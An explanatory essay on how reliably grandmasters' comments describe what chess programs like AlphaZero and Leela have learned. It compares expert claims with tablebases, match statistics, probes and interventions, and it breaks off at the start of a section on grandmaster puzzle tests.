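# How reliable are experts' verbal judgments as a test of what an AI system has learned?

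## What does an expert's comment on an AI system claim, and how can it be checked?

Computer programs now play chess, Go and backgammon better than any person, and some of them learned to do so without human teaching. Researchers who want to know what such a program has learned often ask a strong human player. A chess grandmaster (a holder of the game's highest title), for example, looks at the program's games and says what it is doing and what it seems to understand. This is a verbal report, which means anything a person says or writes about what they, or another agent, are thinking or doing. How much we should believe the report depends on what exactly the expert is claiming and whether anyone can test it. Board games are useful for studying such reports because there is often a right answer about how good a move is.

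### How AlphaZero learns

The standard example of a self-taught program is AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind gave it the rules of each game and no other knowledge of how to play. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability (p) for each possible move and a number (v) between −1 and +1 that estimates the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

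Before it moves, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations from the position. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each candidate, so it does not always play the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

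In self-play the program takes both sides. Each finished game supplies two lessons, the actual result z and the share of visits π that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The sum is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the term with c keeps the parameters from growing too big. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are a little better than those the network makes alone. The network learns to imitate them, the next search starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats. After four hours of this training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion.

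Stockfish is an engine, a program that plays a board game and gives each position a numerical evaluation. At that time, people could read how Stockfish calculated its evaluation, because its programmers had written separate terms for material, mobility, king safety and so on, and had given each a weight. AlphaZero has no such list of terms. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a version with 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for a position, for a total of 327,680 unlabelled numbers.

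Looking at a network's neurons one by one doesn't help much either. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They asked three chess players to score, from 1 to 5, how consistently a unit inside the network responded to the same kind of thing on the board. Single neurons averaged 2.05, while features that a separate algorithm had extracted from the same network averaged 4.15. The network therefore does contain consistent features, but finding them takes much longer than getting a grandmaster's opinion. Lin and colleagues still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque".

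### Four claims in one comment

Suppose a commentator watches a chess program push a pawn in front of its own king and says, "Pawn to h4 is the strongest move here, and typical of this program's taste for attack. It understands that the black king is short of defenders. Nobody had thought of this plan before." This is an invented example of a familiar kind of comment. It contains four claims, and each could be wrong even if the others were right.

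| Claim | Words in the comment | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "the strongest move here" | Another move leads to a better result |
| Style | "typical of this program's taste for attack" | The program attacks no more often than other strong players |
| Reason or concept | "It understands that the black king is short of defenders" | Information about the defenders plays no part in the choice |
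| Novelty | "Nobody had thought of this plan before" | An earlier game or book contains the plan |

If h4 wins by force and every alternative only draws, the claim about the move's quality is true. But a pawn on h4 also guards g5, and the network may have given the move a high probability because it keeps a black bishop off that square. In that case, the network would still choose h4 if researchers erased whatever information it holds about the king's defenders. The commentator would have found a good reason to play h4, but not the reason the network chose it. The position and the move are the same either way, so the board can't show which reason led to the choice.

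Philosophers have argued over this for decades using a chess example. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from Daniel Dennett's story of a program designer who says of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because an opponent who believes it can count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing inside the program represents this thought. Cummins suggests two ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its scoring rule was designed for later stages of the game and rewards aggression, few early moves will score well enough, and the queen will come out too soon. Or the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins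 remarks, early queen moves are really the opponent's goal. In both cases, the designer's remark is correct as a description of the program's style but false as an account of what it thinks.

Ordinary chess writing mixes these claims. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected about 298,000 moves with comments from an online forum and sorted the sentences with an automatic classifier. About 31% gave a plan or rationale, and only 8% judged the quality of the move. These proportions are rough, because the classifier was right about rationales only 65% of the time on held-out examples. Still, people seem to explain moves far more often than they judge them. The forum's players were annotating their own games, so they had at least some access to the plans behind the moves, whereas a grandmaster who writes the same kind of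 sentence about AlphaZero has no such access.

An explanation can be tested in part without knowing the player's reasons. *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores AI-written commentary on five games, using different tests for description, analysis and background. It breaks each analytical passage into small propositions, links the propositions that the text connects, and checks whether each proposition and each link holds in the game. This is a sensible way to find out whether "the black king is short of defenders" is true of the position, but it does not test whether that fact influenced the player's choice of move.

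### Testing whether a move is good

Quality is the easiest of the four to check, and in a small part of chess the check is exact. Every chess position has a definite value under perfect play: a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) defines an error as a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it. Turning a forced win into a draw is therefore an error, but choosing a slower win is not.

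A tablebase lists the exact value of every position with a given small set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards, starting from checkmates and known wins and working out which positions lead to them. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including kings, and full eight-piece tables are not expected soon. In February 2026 the free chess server Lichess announced a partial eight-piece table. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it holds 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in play.

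These tables have revealed errors in human judgment of chess endings. In the famous ending of the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, a single bishop move at move 66 would have held the draw, but analysts took about thirty years to establish that convincingly. An extension of the same method solved a nine-piece ending from a 2012 game between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian and showed that White could win. Lichess notes that both players and a commentator had missed things in it.

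However, a chess game begins with 32 pieces, and most comments about AlphaZero concern positions with many pieces still on the board. No human or computer knows what perfect play is in those positions, according to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), so a stronger engine is usually used as the standard instead. Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Leela scores it from −1 to 1, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains that this score predicts the expected result under best play.

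*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) measures how good the substitute is in endings of three to five pieces by comparing both engines with tablebases. Without any search, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn positions. For Leela's network, the rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Error rates were much higher in some endings, such as drawn endings of queen against rook, where Stockfish's network erred 9.6% of the time. A short search of up to 400 positions removed many of the mistakes in the endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

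Search does not always correct an engine's errors. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela failed to find after examining 60 million positions. Its network had given the key first move a probability of 7.4%, and 92.5% of the search went into a different move. Anderson and colleagues point out that even an accurate engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-scoring move a mistake. For comments on superhuman play, the engine also has to be stronger than the program under discussion. If the 2017 Stockfish gave a low score to a move AlphaZero chose, that was poor evidence against AlphaZero.

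Another check is a rollout, in which the tester plays the position out many times after a given move and averages the results. Backgammon players rely heavily on rollouts because the dice make any single game a bad guide. If each game ends in a win or a loss and the chances are near even, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. More games cannot correct a fault in the program that plays them, however. If the program handles a certain type of position badly for one side, the average will be wrong even when the standard error is small.

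Match results measure strength over whole games. The usual unit is the Elo difference, the gap in strength between two players:

D = 400 log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

Here S is the share of the available points that a player scores, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In its 100-game match with Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It scored 28 + 36 = 64 points, so S = 0.64 and D = 400 log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100. A rating gap of 400 would give the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91.

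A hundred games are enough to show that AlphaZero was ahead, but not precisely by how much. The 28 wins and 72 draws, taken at face value, give a 95% range for D of roughly 70 to 135. Smaller gaps take far more games to detect. In a test posted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish without tablebases scored 49.82% over 50,000 games against Stockfish with them. That is a difference of −1.26 Elo, plus or minus 1.46, so even 50,000 games were not enough to show whether the tablebases helped.

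A match result is weak evidence about any one move, because a program can play a bad move in the middle of the game and still win. The result is evidence about an expert's comment only if the games start from the position that the comment is about. Silver and colleagues did something similar when they ran 100-game matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings.

### Testing style and novelty

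"Taste for attack" is a claim about many games and, implicitly, about other players, so one striking sacrifice does not establish it. Checking it requires counting how often the system attacks and how often other players do.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show one way to measure a network's preferences. They take a human concept that an older version of Stockfish can score, such as the safety of one's own king, and calculate how much each legal move would change the score. They weight each change by the probability the network gives the move, then add up the results. Averaged over many positions, the total shows whether the network tends to favour moves that raise the score or lower it. They compared the layers of a single network this way and found that the later layers favoured safety. Testing the invented comment would mean computing the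 same figure for other strong players in the same positions, because any strong program will attack in an attacking position.

Testing whether a chess idea is new requires a search of old games and books, which an engine or tablebase cannot replace. The result depends on how one describes the idea. It is easier to show from a database that no earlier game contained h4 in this exact position than to show that no one had ever pushed a rook's pawn for the same purpose in a similar one. An expert who says "I have never seen this" is describing their own memory, and the remark becomes evidence of novelty only after someone has searched the earlier games and books.

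### Testing reasons and concepts

To find out why a network chose a move, researchers have to look inside it. The simpler of their two main tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a named concept from the network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues ran up to 100,000 positions per concept through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity z at one layer. They then fitted a weighted sum, w·z + b, to predict the concept's value in each position, such as a score for piece mobility. If the sum predicts the concept in positions not used in the fitting, the layer carries information about it. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of sum to the raw board and to random numbers. Without such controls, a good fit might reflect only information already plain in the input, or the flexibility of the method.

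A probe establishes a correlation, and McGrath and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a probe has picked up the concept itself or something that tends to accompany it. For example, one of their probes predicted Stockfish's overall score quite well, but its predictions were far too favourable to White in 12 positions. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The probe was apparently responding to the possible capture, which Stockfish deals with in its search and leaves out of that score.

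Even a faithful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly support the claim that information is present, and interventions the claim that behaviour depends on it. An intervention changes the activity inside the network and measures the effect on the output.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used an intervention called activation patching to test whether Leela's network looks ahead without a search. They took puzzles with a single winning move and made a slightly altered copy of each, for example by adding or removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but had little effect on a weaker network's. They ran Leela's network on both versions, then ran it on the original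 again, this time replacing its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered copy. The drop in the probability of the winning move shows how much the network's choice depended on the activity it replaced.

Overwriting the square where the player's *following* move would land cut the winning move's chances by an amount equal, on average, to a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the winning move itself, even the most influential of the other squares had an effect more like a fall from 50% to 37%. This gives causal evidence for a commentator's claim that the program chose its move in one of these puzzles with the next one in mind. Jenner and colleagues had picked hard puzzles that Leela solved, and they do not claim that it looks ahead everywhere. Probing and patching can also give different results. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead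 behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found by probing that the same kind of network encodes the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the encoding affects the network's choice.

Sandmann and colleagues provide the best demonstration of how badly a move can mislead an observer about the reasons behind it. They examined puzzles that Leela's network, running without search, gets wrong. In thousands of them, the winning move was the network's top choice in a middle layer but not by the end. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network's final choice was a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too, and in 97% of them the network's own estimate of the result was better after the winning move than after the move it chose. This is evidence against what a commentator would naturally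 say, that the program had not seen the sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal activity so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Interventions are the only check in this list that gives direct evidence about a reason, but they have weaknesses. The experimenter must choose what to overwrite, what to replace it with and what to measure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) cites a systematic comparison in which these choices changed the conclusion for the same network and data, so it applies six different interventions and relies on no single one. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a forced change may push the network into a state that never arises in play, where its output means little.

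### Reliability and validity

When no direct check is available, people tend to ask a second expert. Agreement between experts measures reliability, which is how closely judgments match when the same person repeats them or different people make them. Validity is how accurately a judgment describes its subject. Judgments can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too high.

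Experts can agree about a move and still be wrong, because they may share an error. Suppose the true value of a move is t and expert i reports t + b + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that expert's private error and b is an error that all the experts share. Averaging over many experts cancels the private errors but leaves b unchanged. Chess professionals have read the same books and studied the same games, so b need not be small, and it is likely to be largest for play unlike anything in those books. If twenty grandmasters agree about a strange move, their agreement may be little more evidence than one grandmaster's opinion. We can use statistics of agreement to study the private errors, but detecting b requires a comparison with something outside the group, such as a tablebase.

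Automated judges can also be consistent without being equally accurate. Zheng and colleagues ran their automatic scoring of commentary three times, and the scores varied by less than 3.5% of their average. Its individual decisions matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time on most steps, but only 81% of the time on whether a piece of reasoning actually held in the game.

Disagreement is more informative in one respect, because when two experts contradict each other, we know at least one is wrong even if we don't know the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applies this idea to the chess engine Leela by having it evaluate a position and then its mirror image. The two evaluations should be identical, so any difference reveals an error, even in positions that no human can judge.

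### The form of the verdict

Expert opinions about programs come in several forms, and some deserve more trust than others. Live commentators are under pressure to keep talking. They often do not yet know the result, which keeps hindsight out of their judgments. But an engine's evaluation is often on the screen, so their verdict on quality may not be their own. It can also be hard to tell which event a spoken remark refers to. Zheng and colleagues had to match transcribed speech to the video by time for soccer and basketball, whereas the written comments they used for chess and Go were already attached to particular turns.

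A written annotation gives its author time to try out alternatives and correct a first impression. The author also knows who won, which makes a successful plan look wiser than it did during the game. In an interview, the researcher chooses the topics. A researcher who asks "What does the program understand about king safety?" already assumes that it understands something, and a polite expert will supply an answer.

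Numerical ratings, like the scores from 1 to 5 that Lin and colleagues collected, put every judge on the same scale, so we can compute how much judges agree and, where the truth is known, how large their errors are. But a rating leaves out the explanation. For example, a grandmaster who gives the move h4 a 5 for strength has not said why the program played it.

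## What did Vladimir Kramnik see in AlphaZero's training, and was he right?

Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, tried to describe what AlphaZero had learned at different stages of its training. His account is unusually useful because we can compare it with what McGrath and colleagues measured inside the network for the same study, which Kramnik co-authored.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each of which updated the network's parameters once using a batch of 4,096 positions from self-play. From a single training run, they chose four saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, taken after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Each checkpoint played 100 games against the next. Kramnik analysed games from all three pairings and gave his view before seeing the study's other results. All four checkpoints come from the first 13% of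 training, so he was describing AlphaZero's early progress rather than the finished program.

| Training steps | Result for the later version | Kramnik's main observation |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material, and the later one has a solid grasp of it |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better in imbalanced positions |
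| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52 wins, 8 losses, the rest probably draws | The later version judges much better which attacks will succeed |

The published score for the last pairing is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which leaves 20 of the 100 games unaccounted for. The later version was ahead by about 164 Elo if the missing games were draws, 263 if it won them all and 85 if it lost them all. A separate test of the same pairing gave differences of 152 and 123 Elo, so the missing games were most likely draws.

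According to Kramnik, AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps went into exchanges that left it short of material, and the next version took advantage. After 32,000 steps, it underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, it could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend against the attack that followed, keep the extra material and win. Kramnik saw less difference between this version and the previous one in positional play and endgames.

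### Comparing his account with the network

Probes can show when information about a concept becomes readable inside the network, but not how much the concept matters to AlphaZero's evaluation. To estimate that, McGrath and colleagues took six scores from Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They then looked for the weighted sum of these scores that came closest to AlphaZero's own value for a position:

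v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Each c is one of the scores, divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are comparable. The tanh function maps the total to a number between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's values. They used 100,000 positions from human games to fit the weights w separately for each checkpoint in three training runs. A large weight for king safety means that AlphaZero's evaluation tends to rise with Stockfish's king-safety score when the other five scores stay the same.

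Kramnik's verdict on material fits these results well. The weight for material was already distinguishable from zero after 2,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues place most of the learning between 10,000 and 30,000. The checkpoint whose grasp of material he thought crude falls early in that period, and the one he thought solid comes just after it. A second regression, which used only the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, fits the word "solid" less well, because the relative values of the pieces settled near the textbook ones only after about 128,000 steps. This need not contradict Kramnik, since a player can stop giving pieces away long before it has worked out exactly what a bishop is worth. But he gave no figure, so we can't say how inaccurate the piece values would have to be to make his verdict false.

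The timing also fits for king safety. Its weight became distinguishable from zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000 onwards, which is where Kramnik noticed the improvement. But the weights for threats and mobility followed much the same timetable, and the probes show a similar pattern, with many concepts becoming much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 steps. These measurements therefore don't single out king safety, which Kramnik considered the main difference between the two versions. He also thought the later version somewhat stronger in all aspects, which McGrath and colleagues count as agreement with their data. It does agree, but this is weak evidence of his insight because the later version had just won 79 games and lost one.

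His phrase "imbalanced positions" shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Stockfish has an imbalance score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side. This score had a small weight in AlphaZero's evaluation at 32,000 training steps, but the weight soon fell back to about zero. That would count against Kramnik if he meant what Stockfish's programmers meant, but chess players use the word much more loosely.

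There is hardly anything to compare for the last pairing, because none of the six scores measures whether an attack will succeed, which depends on the moves that follow. The closest is Stockfish's threats score. The probe for it became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. This decline could mean that AlphaZero had replaced a crude count of threats with a better evaluation of them, as Kramnik's account would lead us to expect, or only that the network had started storing the same information in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

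McGrath and colleagues are more generous, saying that Kramnik's observations match their regression: piece value comes first, then issues related to mobility, and finally a stage of refinement. To get this match, they list king safety, attack and defence under mobility. Yet king safety and mobility are separate scores in their regression, and they never mention mobility when summarizing Kramnik's views on the three pairings. Kramnik and the regression do agree on material, but much of the remaining agreement comes from the choice of headings.

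The two accounts also describe slightly different things. Kramnik watched games by the whole program, which searches ahead before it moves, while the probes and regressions concern the network alone. A search can reveal that a knight is about to be lost even if the network's initial evaluation is wrong. The games would be a more direct check. For every game that the weaker version lost, an engine could find the move at which its position collapsed, and an analyst who did not know which checkpoints were playing could record whether it lost material in an exchange or fell to an attack on the king. If Kramnik was right, the share of losses to king attacks should be higher in the second pairing than in the first.

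### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short forcing sequences, such as a series of captures and checks that wins a piece. Positional play concerns slower advantages, such as a healthier pawn structure. McGrath and colleagues tested this remark in the 2021 version of their paper. They chose 10 openings that tend to lead to tactical positions and 10 that tend to lead to quieter ones, and had successive checkpoints play 1,000 games from each set. According to Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined.

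The later version's lead was larger in the tactical openings both times. The scores below come from solving the Elo formula for the score, S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Training steps | Openings | Elo difference | Score of the later version | Standard error (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 365 | 89.1% | about 12 |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 343 | 87.8% | about 12 |
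| 64,000 against 128,000 | Tactical | 152 | 70.6% | about 9 |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | Positional | 123 | 67.0% | about 9 |

The standard errors are estimates based on the variance of the score in a single game, which is S(1 − S) − d/4, where d is the share of draws. The games Kramnik saw suggest that d is about 0.2 for the earlier pairing and 0.4 for the later one. If each figure in the table rests on 1,000 games, the 95% range for the gap between tactical and positional openings is 22 ± 34 Elo in the earlier pairing and 29 ± 24 in the later one. So the first gap could easily be due to chance, while the second probably isn't, although its range only narrowly excludes zero.

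Even this is too optimistic, because it treats the 1,000 games as unrelated. They come from only 10 openings, and a program may play one opening well and another badly. If the true Elo difference varies across openings with a standard deviation of 40, the choice of openings alone adds a standard error of about 18 to the gap between the two sets, and more games from the same openings would not reduce it. The later gap of 29 would then be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

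Draws are another possible explanation. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale, because every draw pulls the stronger side's score towards 50%. If the quiet openings led to more draws than the tactical ones, they would show smaller Elo differences even if the later version had improved equally at both kinds of play.

A few extra draws could produce the whole effect. In the games Kramnik saw between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions, wins outnumbered losses by 6.5 to 1. If that ratio held in both sets of openings, about 44% of games were drawn in the tactical set, where the score was 70.6%, and about 54% in the positional set, where it was 67.0%. Ten extra draws in every hundred games would therefore account for the gap of 29 Elo. For the earlier pairing, where the ratio was 79 to 1, a rise in draws from 20% to 22% would be enough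 to explain the gap.

These grounds don't justify dismissing the gap, though, because a draw can also result from a lack of skill. If the later version had learned a great deal about quiet positions, it should have won some of the games it drew. To measure both kinds of improvement on a scale that draws do not compress, one could give the earlier version more thinking time until it scores 50%, then compare how much extra time it needs in each set of openings.

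A more basic weakness is that the test doesn't really measure which skill came first. If tactical skill came first and positional skill caught up later, the tactical openings should show the bigger improvement early on and the positional openings should show it later. But the tactical openings showed the bigger improvement in both pairings, by 22 Elo in the earlier one and 29 in the later one, so there is no sign of positional skill catching up. The results fit Kramnik's other remark, that he saw less of a difference in positional play between the last two versions. McGrath and colleagues would have needed pairings from later in training to show that one skill came before the other.

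Ordinary games would have been difficult to use. Matthew Lai, an engineer on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan (2019) for *Game Changer*, their book on its chess, that towards the end of training about 70–80% of its fast games against itself were draws, and more than 90% at tournament speed. At the other extreme, a 100–0 result corresponds to no finite Elo difference, so ordinary games between the two earliest checkpoints reveal little about which skill improved more.

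McGrath and colleagues call their result circumstantial evidence and say that more work is needed on the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills. They left the test out of the main text when the paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2022. "Circumstantial" seems about right, though it may slightly overstate the strength of the evidence.

### How much the agreement is worth

No second grandmaster looked at the same games separately, so we can't tell which of Kramnik's observations another strong player would have made. We also have his views mostly in his co-authors' paraphrase, which makes it harder to know how confident he was or what else he noticed.

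He probably knew which version was stronger, too. McGrath and colleagues report that he had not seen their other results, but they do not mention hiding the labels. Hiding them would not have helped much, because when one side wins all 100 games, the scores show which version is stronger. Someone who knows that one player is much better and is looking for the reason will tend to read its moves charitably. The same sacrifice looks like deep understanding of the attack when the stronger version plays it and like overconfidence when the weaker one does. The researchers could have reduced this problem by cutting each game off before the result was clear and shuffling the players' labels between games.

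The study also had no foils, which are items included to see whether a judge can tell them from the real thing. For example, Kramnik could have received 100 games between two copies of the same checkpoint. If he had still found that one side understood king safety better, that would have been a reason to doubt his other verdicts. A simpler control would have been to ask him, before he saw any games, in what order he expected a self-taught program to learn chess. Many chess teachers would say that children learn in roughly the same order, with material first, then king safety, then the finer judgment of attacks. If Kramnik had predicted this order in advance, his account could still be true, but it might be based mostly on what he already expected rather than on AlphaZero's games.

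Kramnik's games came from a single training run, which may not represent AlphaZero in general, because McGrath and colleagues found that runs can differ sharply. Their example is a famous choice for Black on the third move of the Ruy Lopez opening, between a pawn move (3...a6) and the knight move that begins the Berlin defence (3...Nf6), which Kramnik was the first to champion at the highest level. Of four fully trained networks, two gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and strongly preferred the pawn move. A grandmaster who had seen only one of these networks could easily have said that AlphaZero favours the Berlin, or that it avoids it. The order in which the concepts appear seems more stable, since the regression covers three runs, but the finer points of Kramnik's account lack that support.

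The most serious problem is that Kramnik and the probes may share an error. He learned to talk about material, king safety and mobility from the same chess tradition that Stockfish's programmers drew on when they wrote its scores. If AlphaZero does not divide up the game as that tradition does, we could not tell from their agreement.

The shared vocabulary seems to leave a lot out. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either choosing moves or computing something outside their set of concepts. They also extracted recurring patterns of activity without using human labels, and most of those from the later layers remain unexplained. Kramnik also suspected that people may be missing important patterns. He told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find meaning in ones that "actually make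 little sense for humans". Neither his commentary nor a probe for a named concept could identify such a pattern, although Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters.

The difficulty is likely to be worse outside chess. Chess programmers had spent decades turning phrases like "king safety" into formulas. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, welcomes the study but raises the concern that its approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can write reliable code for the concepts.

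### What AlphaZero does with material

Another expert description, from before the probes, was more surprising. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and his co-author Natasha Regan studied more than two thousand previously unpublished AlphaZero games, according to The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)*. They devoted a chapter to sacrifices "for time, space and damage", in which AlphaZero gives up material for a long-term advantage. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* says AlphaZero seems to place less value on material.

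One of their examples is an endgame against Stockfish. AlphaZero, playing Black, let a white knight take its far-advanced a-pawn, which Sadler considered one of Black's strongest assets. While the knight was away, AlphaZero pushed its pawns on the other side of the board and shut in White's king. Losing the a-pawn also opened a file through which a black rook later entered White's position. AlphaZero won. Sadler had expected a different plan and says this one took him completely by surprise, which is some evidence that he wasn't just finding what he was looking for.

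DeepMind also gave Sadler and Regan a record of AlphaZero's search at move 30 of another game, in which the program had sacrificed two pawns in the opening. Early in that search AlphaZero put its expected score at 65.7%, which shows, independently of any commentator's judgment, that it rated its position as favourable. Sadler and Regan's explanation was that AlphaZero's network probably assesses material in a "fluid, situation-dependent way", whereas Stockfish 8 adds up separate scores. Lai gave a related reason. A traditional engine applies a concept such as mobility in almost every position, so its programmers have to keep the weight low, but a neural network can learn to give the concept a large influence only where it matters.

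The later measurements partly support this. McGrath and colleagues found that after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers of AlphaZero's network. In the regression, as Doggers describes it, the weight for material rose early in training, levelled off and then fell, while mobility and king safety gained in importance. Sadler and Regan had published their description two years before, so they could not have fitted it to these results. But the two projects were not entirely separate. McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 partly to relate their findings to Sadler and Regan's book, and one of them, Nenad Tomašev, had reviewed the book's chess content.

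The regression shows that material had less weight in AlphaZero's evaluations later in training than earlier. The claim in DeepMind's post compares AlphaZero with other players, and testing that would require fitting the same weights to another strong engine's evaluations. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces ended up close to those in beginners' books.

Kramnik's account shows why "less value on material" should not be taken too simply. In the games he saw, the 128,000-step version showed its superiority by accepting its opponent's sacrifices, keeping the material and winning, whereas the fully trained program in Sadler and Regan's games did so by making sacrifices. Both could follow from a better sense of when material matters, as "situation-dependent" implies. A regression that gives material a single weight for all positions cannot test this idea properly. A better test would add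 a term for material multiplied by mobility and check whether it improves the prediction of AlphaZero's values in positions not used to fit the regression.

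## Can grandmasters use the ideas they praise in AlphaZero?

Kramnik described AlphaZero's progress in terms chess players already use, so his account could not show whether people can learn something new from the program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that are rare in human games, turned them into puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. The grandmasters commented on the ideas, as Kramnik had, but they also had to find the right moves in positions they had not seen before.

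### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network stores it as a direction in its internal activity. They represent this direction as a list of weights v, as in a probe. For the activity z at one layer, v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find concepts that nobody has named, Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero's search. They took the line AlphaZero preferred and one it thought worse, and recorded the network's activity in every position along both. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies

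v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where the plus marks the preferred line and the minus the worse one. (A list of zeros would satisfy this as written, so the calculation must also require some minimum gap.) Keeping v small sets most of its numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

A single pair of lines is consistent with several meanings of v. If AlphaZero prefers a rook move to winning a pawn, v might measure the rook's activity or the safety of a king that the rook guards. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. They also ignored pairs in which AlphaZero valued the two lines about equally, because its choice between them could be arbitrary.

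They chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network from late in training, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. They focused on two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, for example, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones, although the raw positions were about equally varied.

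Most of the candidates were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that another network could learn. For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the preferred and rejected lines fitted the same concept vector v. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the teacher network's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than one trained on positions that shared a concept.

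The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild v from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match at every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter selects ideas that are rare in human games, as represented inside AlphaZero's network, but people may still know some of them. A grandmaster might avoid a familiar idea because it looks too risky.

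### What the grandmasters did

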